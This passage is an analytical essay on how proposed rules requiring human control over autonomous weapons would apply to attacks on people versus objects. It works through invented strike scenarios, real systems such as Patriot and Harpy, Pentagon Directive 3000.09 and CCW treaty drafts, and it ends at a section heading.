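Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could comply with the law better than soldiers do, partly because machines feel no fear. In 2003, after Iraqis had pretended to surrender and then opened fire on US Marines, American soldiers became far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who did not behave correctly while surrendering, according to Jasutis and colleagues. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers could make it wait a few seconds longer to see whether a surrender is genuine.

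The ICRC replied in 2021 that the proper comparison is between people who choose specific targets and people who activate a weapon without choosing its targets, rather than between people and machines, because people use both kinds of weapon. It thinks the second group will do worse, because they know less about what the weapon will hit, where and when.

This is a better comparison, but the answer depends on how often each group would hit the wrong target, and the ICRC gives no figures for that. If frightened soldiers in the first area detected as many tanks as the weapon but mistook 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks, they would attack 10 civilian vehicles, and the weapon would be the safer choice.

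The ICRC is more persuasive when it points out that armies can use better technology without making their weapons autonomous. Suppose a person in the first area checks everything the sensor flags, approving nine in ten tanks and rejecting nine in ten civilian vehicles. She would approve about 8.6 tanks and 0.4 civilian vehicles, and the share of wrong attacks would fall from 30 to about 4 per cent. In the second area the same check would reduce the share from 68 to 19 per cent. These results assume that her mistakes are independent of the sensor's. If she saw only the same blurred image, or approved whatever the program suggested, she would prevent far fewer errors.

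Checking also takes time and needs a communications link, which the enemy may jam. Armies therefore have military reasons to skip the check, but neither reason suggests that skipping it would reduce mistakes.

### What each scope adds to the rule

The persons-only scope would add human control where distinction is hardest. A human would have to control the judgement of whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, and whether that person has surrendered. But it would not restrict the weapon in the first area, although the four civilian vehicles it attacks probably have people in them. It also would not help the passengers on the bus, or the tank crew who want to surrender, if a weapon counts as attacking people only when detecting a person triggers it.

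The two-tier scope would ban the attack in the second area outright. There are precedents for protecting people more strictly than objects. States have banned lasers designed to blind people, and the ICRC notes that this has not stopped them developing lasers for use against equipment. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if they meet conditions, including that each submunition can detect and engage "a single target object".

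For attacks on objects, the effect of the two-tier scope would depend on which limits states chose. The "by nature" limit would protect the bus from a weapon aimed at buses, but it would not reduce the 30 per cent error rate in the first area, because the weapon there is already aimed at tanks. To reduce that rate, states would have to keep such weapons away from civilians or require a person to check the targets.

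The all-targets scope would cover both areas and the bus, and could give the tank crew a chance of being seen surrendering. How much it added would again depend on what counted as enough control. If choosing the profile, the area and the length of the search were enough, a commander might be able to activate the weapon in either area and still comply. If she had to approve each target, there would be fewer errors, but she could still approve the bus because of an old report that it was carrying troops.

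Existing law already forbids directing attacks at the commuters, the surrendering crew or the civilians in either area. But the ICRC observes that states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from that law. Without a new rule, a government could activate the weapon in the first area and argue that its sensor was accurate enough.

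## Proportionality, precautions and responsibility when the target is an object

A weapon aimed at an object can kill civilians without mistaking any of them for a target. A missile that correctly finds a military radar also kills the people standing beside it. If the persons-only scope depends on what triggers the weapon, it excludes this strike, because the radar's signals trigger the missile. The bystanders' protection then depends on the rules of proportionality and precautions. Both rules require a person to predict who will be near the target when the weapon strikes, and someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know when that will be.

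### What the two rules ask of a commander

The rule of proportionality, in article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, concerns the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause. The commander therefore weighs this harm against the military advantage before the attack, using what she can reasonably foresee. The ICRC counts indirect as well as direct harm, however distant or delayed. If the blast would cut power to a town's water pumps, for example, she must include the people who would fall ill.

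The military advantage must be substantial and fairly close in time, so a commander cannot count a hypothetical benefit. It can change from hour to hour. Several states, including Australia, Germany and Britain, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than part by part. The ICRC accepts that a commander who sends circling weapons against radars during an assault on an air-defence system may count what each strike contributes to the assault. But the assault must be a finite event with defined limits, and the commander must justify unrelated strikes one by one.

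Article 57 requires the attacker to warn civilians if circumstances permit and, if several targets offer a similar advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least. She must also cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, even after launch. Most of these duties extend only to what is feasible, meaning practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations.

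### A radar and a market

In this invented example, a commander wants to destroy an unstaffed enemy radar at the edge of a town because her aircraft will cross the area at 8.30. The radar transmits only now and then. At 8.00 she launches a weapon that can circle for two hours and will dive on the radar as soon as it transmits. There is an 80 per cent chance that the weapon dives in the first hour and a 20 per cent chance that it dives in the second.

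Few people are nearby at launch, and a strike before 9.00 would kill or injure one civilian on average. At 9.00 a market opens across the road, and a strike after that would kill or injure 30. Suppose that more than 10 civilian casualties would be excessive for this radar, although the Protocol sets no number.

| What the commander assesses | Expected civilian casualties | Within the limit of 10? |
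|---|---|---|
| Conditions at launch | 1 | Yes |
| The average over two hours | 6.8 | Yes |
| Every possible strike | 1 before 9.00, 30 afterwards | No |
| Every possible strike, if the weapon destroys itself at 9.00 | 1 | Yes |

Looking only at conditions at launch is clearly a mistake, because the weapon may strike an hour after they have changed. Averaging is easier to defend, but it would let the commander launch a weapon that she knows has a one in five chance of striking beside a crowded market. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8, which is under the limit, and a government could argue that this is the harm the attack "may be expected" to cause.

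The ICRC's view is that she must judge every possible strike in advance, which rules out both methods. She has to account only for changes that are reasonably foreseeable and relevant, such as a market that opens every morning at nine. Nobody could meet the standard if it covered everything that could happen, since any weapon can malfunction.

In the second hour the expected harm is higher and the advantage is smaller. Once her aircraft have crossed and returned, destroying the radar is worth less to her, so the number of casualties that would count as excessive falls below 10.

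### Limits on time, area and number of engagements

The simplest remedy is to shorten the search. If the weapon destroys itself over empty ground at 9.00, every strike it can make has an expected toll of one. The commander gives up a one in five chance of hitting the radar, but those strikes would all come after her aircraft have gone. She would be wise to set the timer even earlier, because stallholders arrive before the market opens.

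Restricting a weapon to a smaller area reduces uncertainty about where it will strike. Suppose a commander knows of one radar, but the weapon could attack any radar of the same type within 20 kilometres, and the enemy may have put one beside a block of flats. She would have to assess a strike there too, probably without knowing who lives in the flats. If she restricts the weapon to within one kilometre of the radar she knows about, the area is 400 times smaller and the flats are outside it.

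The number of engagements matters because each strike changes the situation for the next. If a commander launches four weapons to be sure of destroying a radar and one succeeds, the other three keep circling and will attack any similar radar that transmits. By then, one of those radars may have little military value, or may stand next to the road that ambulances are using to reach casualties of the first strike. If she launches a single weapon that can strike only once, she has only one strike to assess.

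These limits work only if her information is right. If a patrol reports at 8.40 that the market has opened early, the timer will not help, and she must cancel the attack if she can. That requires a weapon she can monitor and call off. The ICRC considers that neither advance instructions nor a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism is enough by itself. It also argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse failing to take a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted aircraft could have destroyed the radar and turned back from the market, she may have been obliged to send it instead.

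The word "feasible" leaves her some room to disagree. She could answer that the radar would have guided missiles at the aircraft, or that the enemy was jamming the link she needed to call off the weapon. These are good reasons for not sending the aircraft or for launching without a link, but they do not explain why she set a two-hour search when she could have set a shorter one.

Supervision also has weaknesses. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that people struggle to keep up with fast systems and to stay alert while slow ones do nothing. An operator who has watched a silent radar for 50 minutes may miss the first stallholders. The display can also influence her, as she may react differently to a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile than to a 5 per cent probability that it is not.

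### What each scope would require of this commander

If a persons-only requirement for human control applies only when a person triggers the weapon, it would add nothing to the existing duties of a commander who attacks an object near a market. It would apply if she sent a weapon to hunt a lone sentry in an empty field. The sentry, a lawful target, would then have the benefit of human control, but the civilians in the market would not.

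If the test is instead whether the attacker can foresee deaths, the persons-only scope covers the radar strike. But the commander who has overlooked the market needs the requirement most, yet she would conclude that no one is at risk and that it does not apply to her.

The all-targets scope would apply whatever she believed about the surroundings, but its effect would depend on the definition of control. If she only had to choose the radar and order the launch, she could comply and still hit the crowd. Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, she would need enough information to ensure that the attack was lawful, so she would have to find out about the market. The stricter conditions that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in 2014 would rule out any weapon she could not call off.

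The two-tier scope would allow the attack within limits. The ICRC's version would restrict the duration, area and number of engagements, and require supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon as far as feasible. If that was not feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or neutralise itself. The radar would be a permissible target because it is a military objective by nature. But the ICRC's proposal to keep such weapons away from civilians altogether would forbid the launch even at 8.00, when she expects one civilian casualty and proportionality would allow the strike.

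A government that expects to fight near towns will probably find this too strict. But the ICRC's limit has the advantage of not depending on the commander's forecast of how many people will be near the radar at a particular minute. Investigators can also check a limit more easily than a judgement. After the strike, they could find out whether she had set a timer, and for what hour, but might never learn how carefully she had thought about the market.

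### Whether existing law already requires this

On the ICRC's reading, existing law already forbids the two-hour launch, so opponents of a new requirement can say that current law handles this case. Trabucco takes a similar position, noting that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only that weapons and methods comply with existing obligations. If an autonomous weapon passes a legal review and meets those obligations, she sees little reason to treat meaningful human control as a further legal duty. She also thinks Article 36's demand that commanders have adequate information about the target area adds nothing, because the law already requires it.

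She also thinks the debate concentrates too much on the operator, since people exercise judgement when they design a weapon and when they decide where to use it. This is true of the radar weapon, whose designers chose the signal that attracts it. But neither the designers nor the people who reviewed the weapon years earlier could know when a particular town's market opens, so somebody has to find that out shortly before the launch.

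When judgement is spread over a long process, there is also a risk that nobody exercises it at the end. Ekelhof, who otherwise trusts the targeting process, quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in daily details can lose sight of the objectives, until operations become "blind target servicing".

The best reply to Trabucco is that the law requires judgement but does not settle what form it must take. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts affirmed that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. That leaves open whether the commander may average the harm over two hours, whether a timer is a sufficient precaution and whether somebody must watch the weapon. Two governments could answer these questions differently in good faith, so that one would launch the weapon and the other would not. The ICRC wants a treaty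 partly to settle such disagreements, but a treaty would help only if its text answered the questions, and a bare requirement of "meaningful human control" would not answer any of them.

### Who is responsible for the deaths

Suppose the weapon does strike beside the crowded market and kills people there. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that autonomous weapons would often leave nobody a court could punish for such deaths. A crime requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine cannot have intentions. International courts generally try only human beings, and punishing a machine would neither deter it nor mean anything to it.

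The commander might escape as well. She is directly responsible only if she intended the crime. The law also punishes commanders for the crimes of their subordinates, but Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying this to a machine:

- The subordinate must have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do.
- The commander must have known of the crime or had information alarming enough to make her inquire. It is unclear whether one weapon's mistake would put her on notice about every weapon of the same model.
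- She must have failed to prevent or punish the crime. She cannot punish a machine, and it may act too fast for her to stop it.
- She must have had effective control, which she may lose if communications fail.

How far this applies to the radar attack depends on what the commander did. If she knew about the market and chose the two-hour search anyway, the weapon's autonomy would not protect her, because launching an attack knowing that it will be disproportionate is a war crime that states must prosecute. If she never asked what was across the road, she has probably violated the rule on precautions, but she has committed a war crime only if she was reckless. If she set the weapon to destroy itself at 9.00 and the timer failed, no one acted with criminal intent, and the result is the gap that Human Rights Watch describes.

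The responsibility gap seems smaller when the target is an object, for two reasons. First, Human Rights Watch's comparison of an autonomous weapon to a subordinate soldier fits a machine that makes complicated choices about people better than one that homes in on a radar signal. The simpler weapon is easier to predict, so it is easier to show that the commander foresaw what it would do. Second, if the weapon destroys only an empty lorry by mistake, compensation repairs most of the damage, and few people would demand that anyone go to prison.

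Neither reason depends strictly on the target. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous weapon that patrols an area of sea with torpedoes, attacks whatever it identifies as an enemy warship, and sinks a cruise ship. Its designers built it to attack objects, yet everyone aboard the ship dies and possibly nobody is criminally liable. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends on how predictable the weapon is and whether anyone dies. Attacks on objects are often more predictable, but the cruise ship and the market show that they can be just as deadly.

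Human Rights Watch also doubts that armies would limit such weapons to safe places and purposes. Before the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, defenders of those weapons often argued that armies could lawfully use them against a military target in an empty desert. Even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas.

Human Rights Watch finds that the law largely blocks lawsuits by relatives of the dead, even in the United States, where litigation is common. The American military and its contractors are immune from suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. Without that immunity, the relatives would still have to prove a defect in very complex software, and the deaths alone would not prove one.

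### Whether a control requirement would close the gap

In its 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch argued that requiring meaningful human control would close the accountability gap. A commander who decides when a weapon fires at its target would be directly liable for an unlawful strike, because she would know about it and could prevent it. States could also make it a crime to use any weapon without such control, even if the weapon caused no harm.

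Crootof disagrees that human control would close the responsibility gap. An operator might make an informed decision to launch a well-tested and largely predictable weapon that then does something unforeseen and seriously violates IHL. Investigators could identify the person supposedly in control, but a court could not convict her, because international criminal law punishes only wilful acts, which courts usually take to mean intentional or reckless ones. Crootof thinks the gap will remain unless that standard changes.

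She is right about accidents, and her point also applies to human decisions. A pilot who bombs the market because he honestly mistakes it for a depot is in full control of his aircraft and has probably committed no war crime. Human Rights Watch is right that a separate offence of using a weapon without adequate control would catch some commanders whom the present law misses, but creating that offence would change criminal law, and its scope would have to match that of the control requirement. If the requirement covered only weapons triggered by detecting people, the commander who sent the radar weapon would not commit the offence, even if she had no control over it after launch.

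Crootof proposes making states pay for "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which the state is responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. She compares the situation with the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many people and courts developed modern tort law in response. She prefers state liability to a ban because she considers autonomous weapons too useful to criminalise. She also argues for strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

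A war tort would treat the market and the cruise ship alike, whatever the weapon was aimed at. It could also encourage restraint before the launch, because a government that had to pay for every unlawful strike would have a financial reason to limit how long its weapons search and how large an area they cover.

Human Rights Watch accepts that holding the state that used the weapon responsible would be relatively easy. But it argues that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it neither condemns the person who did wrong nor deters others. This objection is stronger for the people killed in the market than for the owner of a destroyed lorry. Crootof could answer that when a timer has failed there may be no wrongdoer to condemn, and that the families are better off with compensation and a formal finding against the state than with nothing.

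War torts would still leave some victims without a remedy. If the weapon had struck at 8.30 and killed the one civilian the commander expected nearby, the attack would have been lawful. Crootof (2022) observes in *War Torts* that no entity is liable for such harm, however many civilians it affects. This gap comes from the law of armed conflict itself and exists for artillery as much as for autonomous weapons.

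States also seem unlikely to accept such liability. Crootof's 2016 article cites environmental law, where governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border damage, but few have entered into force.

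## What each scope would permit and forbid among weapons in use

Armed forces already use weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, mostly against objects. The ICRC counts among them mines, sensor-fused munitions, some loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target), the rapid-fire guns that protect ships, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at a tank. Except for mines, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, military radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians, and almost all have an operator who can intervene.

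The table applies the three scopes to seven weapons. An attack counts as an attack on people only if a person, or a sensor reading that represents a person, triggers the weapon. The table uses a moderate definition of control because strict conditions, such as those of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would rule out most of the weapons listed.

| Weapon | What it attacks | What the operator decides | Persons-only scope | All-targets scope | Two-tier scope |
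|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Incoming missiles and aircraft | When to allow automatic fire and when to stop it | No requirement | Allowed if supervision counts as control | Allowed within limits |
| Iron Dome | Rockets, shells and drones | Normally, each launch | No requirement | Allowed | Allowed; automatic fire over towns doubtful |
| Patriot | Missiles and aircraft | Each launch, or only whether to stop one | No requirement | Allowed if the crew are well enough informed | Allowed within limits |
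| Harpy | Radars that transmit | Type of radar, area and launch | No requirement | Doubtful for long searches | Short searches away from civilians |
| Sensor-fused shell | Vehicles | Where and when to fire | No requirement | Allowed against vehicles the gunners know about | Allowed within limits |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | People | Each shot, unless the gun fires automatically | Automatic fire forbidden | Automatic fire forbidden | Automatic fire forbidden |
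| Drone that steers itself at the end | Whatever the pilot marks | The target | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered, because a person selects the target |

### Guns and missiles that defend ships and bases

Phalanx, the American gun, finds fast incoming objects with its own radar, fires at them and corrects its aim by tracking its shells. The crew choose when to switch it to automatic fire and can order it to stop, but they have little time for anything else. A missile flying at 290 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds, and one flying three times as fast covers them in little more than two.

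Iron Dome gives its crew more time. The system calculates where each rocket will land, so the crew can ignore those heading for open ground. A soldier normally approves the launch of an interceptor. Patriot, an American system with a longer range, attacks aircraft as well as missiles. An operator orders each launch in one mode, but in automatic mode the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it.

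The two-tier scope would allow all three, because missiles and military aircraft are military objectives by nature. But the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians fits Iron Dome poorly, because the system exists to protect towns. On a strict reading of the proposal, its crew could never let it fire automatically there. The ICRC could answer that interceptions happen in empty sky, although the wreckage can fall on people below.

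Weapons that shoot at objects can also kill people by accident. In an American exercise in 1989, a Phalanx gun hit its target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some of the shells struck the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target, though both crew members ejected safely.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

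On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The operators had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence.

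The British board of inquiry found several causes besides the operators' decision:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad.
- The operators' training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, and had taught them little about spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew lacked the wider picture of friendly air traffic.
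- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

The board also thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the operators had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. An officer reportedly ordered the crew only to bring the launchers to readiness, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot had worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended that operators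 be more involved and have more control.

People supervised the weapon in both cases. The operators who shot down the Tornado gave the order themselves, but they had poor information and a misleading display, so they did not know enough to tell that the machine was wrong.

A persons-only requirement would not have applied to either launch, because a flight path that resembled a missile's triggered the weapon. A test of whether the attacker can foresee deaths would not have covered the launches either, since operators who think they are shooting down a missile don't expect to kill anyone. Distinction and proportionality would have added little protection, because they protect civilians and the dead were allied airmen. An all-targets requirement would have applied, and the battery that shot down the Tornado would probably have failed it even under Horowitz and Scharre's fairly lenient definition,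 which requires enough information about the target and proper training.

More human control does not always mean fewer mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. They mistook it for a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's combat system correctly recorded that it was climbing.

### Weapons that search for radars and tanks

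The Israeli Harpy is the closest real counterpart to the radar-hunting weapon in the market example. Its operators choose which radar signals it looks for and which area it searches, then launch it. It can circle for hours before it dives on a matching radar. Operators of the original model have no part in the attack after launch.

The maker also sells a related weapon, Harop, which sends video to an operator who can approve or abort the attack. An army required to keep human control over every attack could use a weapon like Harop unless the enemy jammed the link. Jamming is likely near air defences, so the army would lose some capability. Human control can also widen the choice of targets, because Harop's operator can select anything the camera shows and the weapon does not depend on radar signals. In 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop against a bus carrying Armenian volunteers.

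Sensor-fused shells search for much less time. The Franco-Swedish Bonus shell releases two submunitions, each of which scans up to 32,000 square metres as it falls, the area of a circle about 200 metres across. A submunition that finds no vehicle destroys itself. Ukraine has used Bonus and a similar German shell, SMArt 155, against Russian armour.

If gunners have seen tanks in that circle, they have in effect chosen the targets, much as they do when they fire a salvo at a tank column in Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme. The all-targets scope could allow this attack without changing the shell. Firing at a wood in the hope that tanks are hiding there is harder to justify, because the gunners do not know what else is in it. The persons-only scope restricts neither attack.

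### The sentry gun and the drones in Ukraine

South Korea's SGR-A1 is the best-known weapon in this group designed to fire at people. Samsung developed the gun for the border strip with North Korea, where soldiers may assume that almost anyone who enters is hostile. Its cameras detect and follow a person, and it can demand a password. Samsung has said that the gun cannot fire without a human order, but other descriptions include an automatic mode.

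All three scopes allow a soldier to fire the gun remotely. The two-tier scope would ban using it in automatic mode, and that use would be very unlikely to meet the control requirement in the other two scopes. Whether using the gun is legal therefore depends on a setting that an outside observer could hardly verify.

In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by live video, and jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. Ukrainian and Russian units therefore use software that takes over at that point. The pilot marks a target on her screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it after the picture disappears. If it covers the last 400 metres at 25 metres a second, she has no control over it for 16 seconds.

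The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has chosen. On that view, a drone that locks on to a tank or soldier its pilot has marked is closer to a guided missile than to a Harpy. All three scopes can permit such a drone, although a marked soldier might surrender, or the software might lose him and follow someone else. The software tracks vehicles more easily than running people, but it can be used on both.

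In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone units had deliberately attacked civilians around Kherson, and that the killings amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. These attacks are poor evidence about autonomy, because pilots watching live video chose the victims. They do show that human control doesn't protect civilians from a pilot who intends to kill them.

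There is much less evidence of drones choosing people on their own. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets using AI. This is one side's account of an enemy weapon, and it does not establish that the drone had attacked people this way. In November 2026, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflict zones, but not widely. The report named neither the zones nor the targets. Anews noted the same month that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

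A UN panel of experts made a similar claim about Libya in 2021, reporting that drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters. The panel described such weapons as able to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that a drone had selected any of the fighters itself. In 2025 the ICRC still described autonomous weapons as being used against objects rather than people.

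Video of a strike will rarely show whether the pilot or the drone chose the target. A drone that a pilot has locked on to a soldier would look the same as one that selected the soldier itself. Investigators would need the drone's software, its settings and the record of its link to the pilot.

### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has a general rule on human judgment that covers force against both people and objects. It distinguishes between the two in its rules on who must approve a weapon. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt from this review.

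The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted certain human-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft against very fast or very numerous attacks. These weapons could select and engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version instead allows them to select and engage "materiel targets", meaning military equipment, so the exemption still does not cover targeting people. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and weapons that protect a base from a distance through a network.

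Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the DoD policy prohibits autonomous attacks on people. A weapon designed for such attacks needs senior review, which the deputy secretary can waive for urgent military need. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, described the 2023 text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the update did not radically change the policy and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

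The policy exempts only some weapons that attack objects. Phalanx and Patriot can qualify because they are defensive and people supervise them. A weapon like Harpy would need the senior review even if it attacked only unstaffed radars. The exemption also depends on intended use, so a Patriot battery that shoots down a friendly aircraft by mistake does not lose its exemption. A crewed enemy aircraft presumably counts as materiel despite the people inside.

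Many weapons are exempt from the review because they are "semi-autonomous", meaning they engage only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. A sensor-fused shell fired at an observed column would therefore be exempt. The drone whose pilot has marked a soldier would be too, because the exemption covers lethal force against people as well as objects.

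The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose new targets if communications failed. The 2023 text does not state this requirement, but a weapon intended to choose new targets by itself would count as autonomous and need the review.

The Pentagon did not change the wording in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the secretary of war to issue an updated directive, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described the 2023 version as current. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions without rebuilding them.

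The rewrite may loosen the policy. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had already adopted a rule that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Given Phalanx, that can be true only if the Pentagon does not count the gun's software as AI.

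The directive is closer to the two-tier scope than to the persons-only scope, since it requires human judgment for all targets and applies extra scrutiny more heavily to weapons aimed at people. But the two-tier scope would ban those weapons, while under the directive they need approval from senior officials. A government can also rewrite its own directive without consulting anyone else, as the events of June 2026 illustrate.

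### Would the all-targets scope ban useful defences?

Critics of the all-targets scope worry most that it would forbid missile defence, where nobody has time to approve every shot. Strict definitions of control would have that effect, as Crootof and also Horowitz and Scharre have argued, but supporters of the scope have two ways to avoid it.

A rule covering every attack could accept supervision as sufficient control. It would then ban few existing defences because, according to the ICRC, militaries already supervise the guns on ships and the protection systems on tanks, and can cancel or suspend an attack. But "supervision" may mean very little. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes a similar point about the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". They set no minimum quality of involvement, and whether a person is in the loop depends on which tasks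 the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on. If it includes only the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, she is merely watching.

Phalanx also allows real control over a period of defence, although not over each shot. An officer who can do nothing in the last seven seconds may still have spent the previous hour watching the sky, keeping friendly aircraft out of the area and deciding whether the threat justified automatic fire. A treaty could require this control by specifying who may switch the weapon to automatic mode, on what information and for how long. The Patriot inquiries suggest that these conditions matter more than having somebody with a veto.

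DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon in effect already applies meaningful human control, though in a disjointed form. If he is right, the all-targets scope would restrict American forces little more than current policy does. But the directive's reviews assess a type of weapon before its use, whereas Article 36 asked for control over each attack.

The other reply is an exemption for defence against missiles, which would suit Phalanx, Iron Dome and the systems that protect tanks. Their targets carry nobody, and there may be no time to consult anyone. The directive provides a model, because it exempts only supervised, local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. Drafters would have to decide whether to include drones. Many drones are slower than missiles, which leaves more time for a human decision, though a swarm could take that time away. According to a 2021 Pentagon press release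 quoted by DiNapoli, the rules of engagement for small drones still required a human in the loop.

If this exemption were based on the intended target, it would have covered the Patriot launches that hit the Tornado and the F/A-18, because the crews believed they were firing at missiles. Drafters could limit the exemption to airspace where the crew have good reason to expect no crewed aircraft, or withdraw it when the battery is cut off from information about friendly flights. Either condition would have excluded the battery that shot down the Tornado. However, the commander of a battery that was under attack and had lost its communications would probably want a further exception for self-defence.

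Supervision seems better than an exemption because it leaves the crew some responsibility when the software misidentifies what is coming. An exemption is simpler and may be necessary for defence against the fastest missiles. Neither would permit sending a Harpy to search a wide area for hours. The usual argument that there are only seconds to react does not apply to the Harpy, because its users are attacking and have time to choose the target or shorten the search.

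## How treaty drafts have drawn the line, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states for a treaty that would treat attacks on people differently from attacks on objects. Five years later, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a non-binding text whose main distinction is between weapons that can comply with IHL and weapons that cannot. The text calls for human control whether the target is a person or an object, but several governments accepted it on the understanding that it adds nothing to existing law.

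### The ICRC's recommendation of 2021

The ICRC proposed two bans. The first would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons it proposed a combination of limits:

- on the types of target, for example only military objectives by nature;
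- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on the way people and machines work together, so that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

The second ban and the limits together form the two-tier scope. The first ban applies whatever the target, so it would cover an unpredictable weapon that attacked only empty radar stations. The ICRC also wanted human control over attacks on objects, as the campaign had proposed in its treaty model of 2019 and 2020.

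In 2021 the ICRC gave two reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people: ethical concern for humanity, and the protection that IHL gives to civilians and to soldiers who are out of the fight. Its August 2026 paper relies mostly on the second. That was probably the better argument to make at the CCW, where several governments are willing to discuss autonomous weapons only as a question of IHL.

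The Group of Governmental Experts took up the idea of limiting targets, but not the ban. Its 2023 report, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises, listed limits on the types of target among the measures states should take when necessary, but did not specify which types.

### The rolling text

At the end of 2023 the parties to the CCW told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let governments that opposed a treaty take part. The group met for ten days in each of the next three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, who gave it a draft called the rolling text. He revised it often, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025.

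Each version opened with a "characterization" of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which determined the weapons that the rest of the text covered. The July 2024 version covered weapon systems that can "select and engage a target without further intervention by a human operator". Article 36 welcomed this wording in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) because it broadly matched the definitions that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots used. A target in this sense can be a soldier, a tank or a radar.

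Delegates then disagreed about whether to add a third function, "identify". This was one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. If a system must perform all three functions to be covered, each added function excludes some weapons. A drone that receives its targets from software on another machine might not identify anything itself. Whether it is covered would then depend on whether the drone and the software are one system.

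GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, characterised lethal autonomous weapons systems as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this characterisation if a person sets the parameters of the target, so a Harpy counts even though its users choose the type of radar it attacks.

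### The dispute over "lethal"

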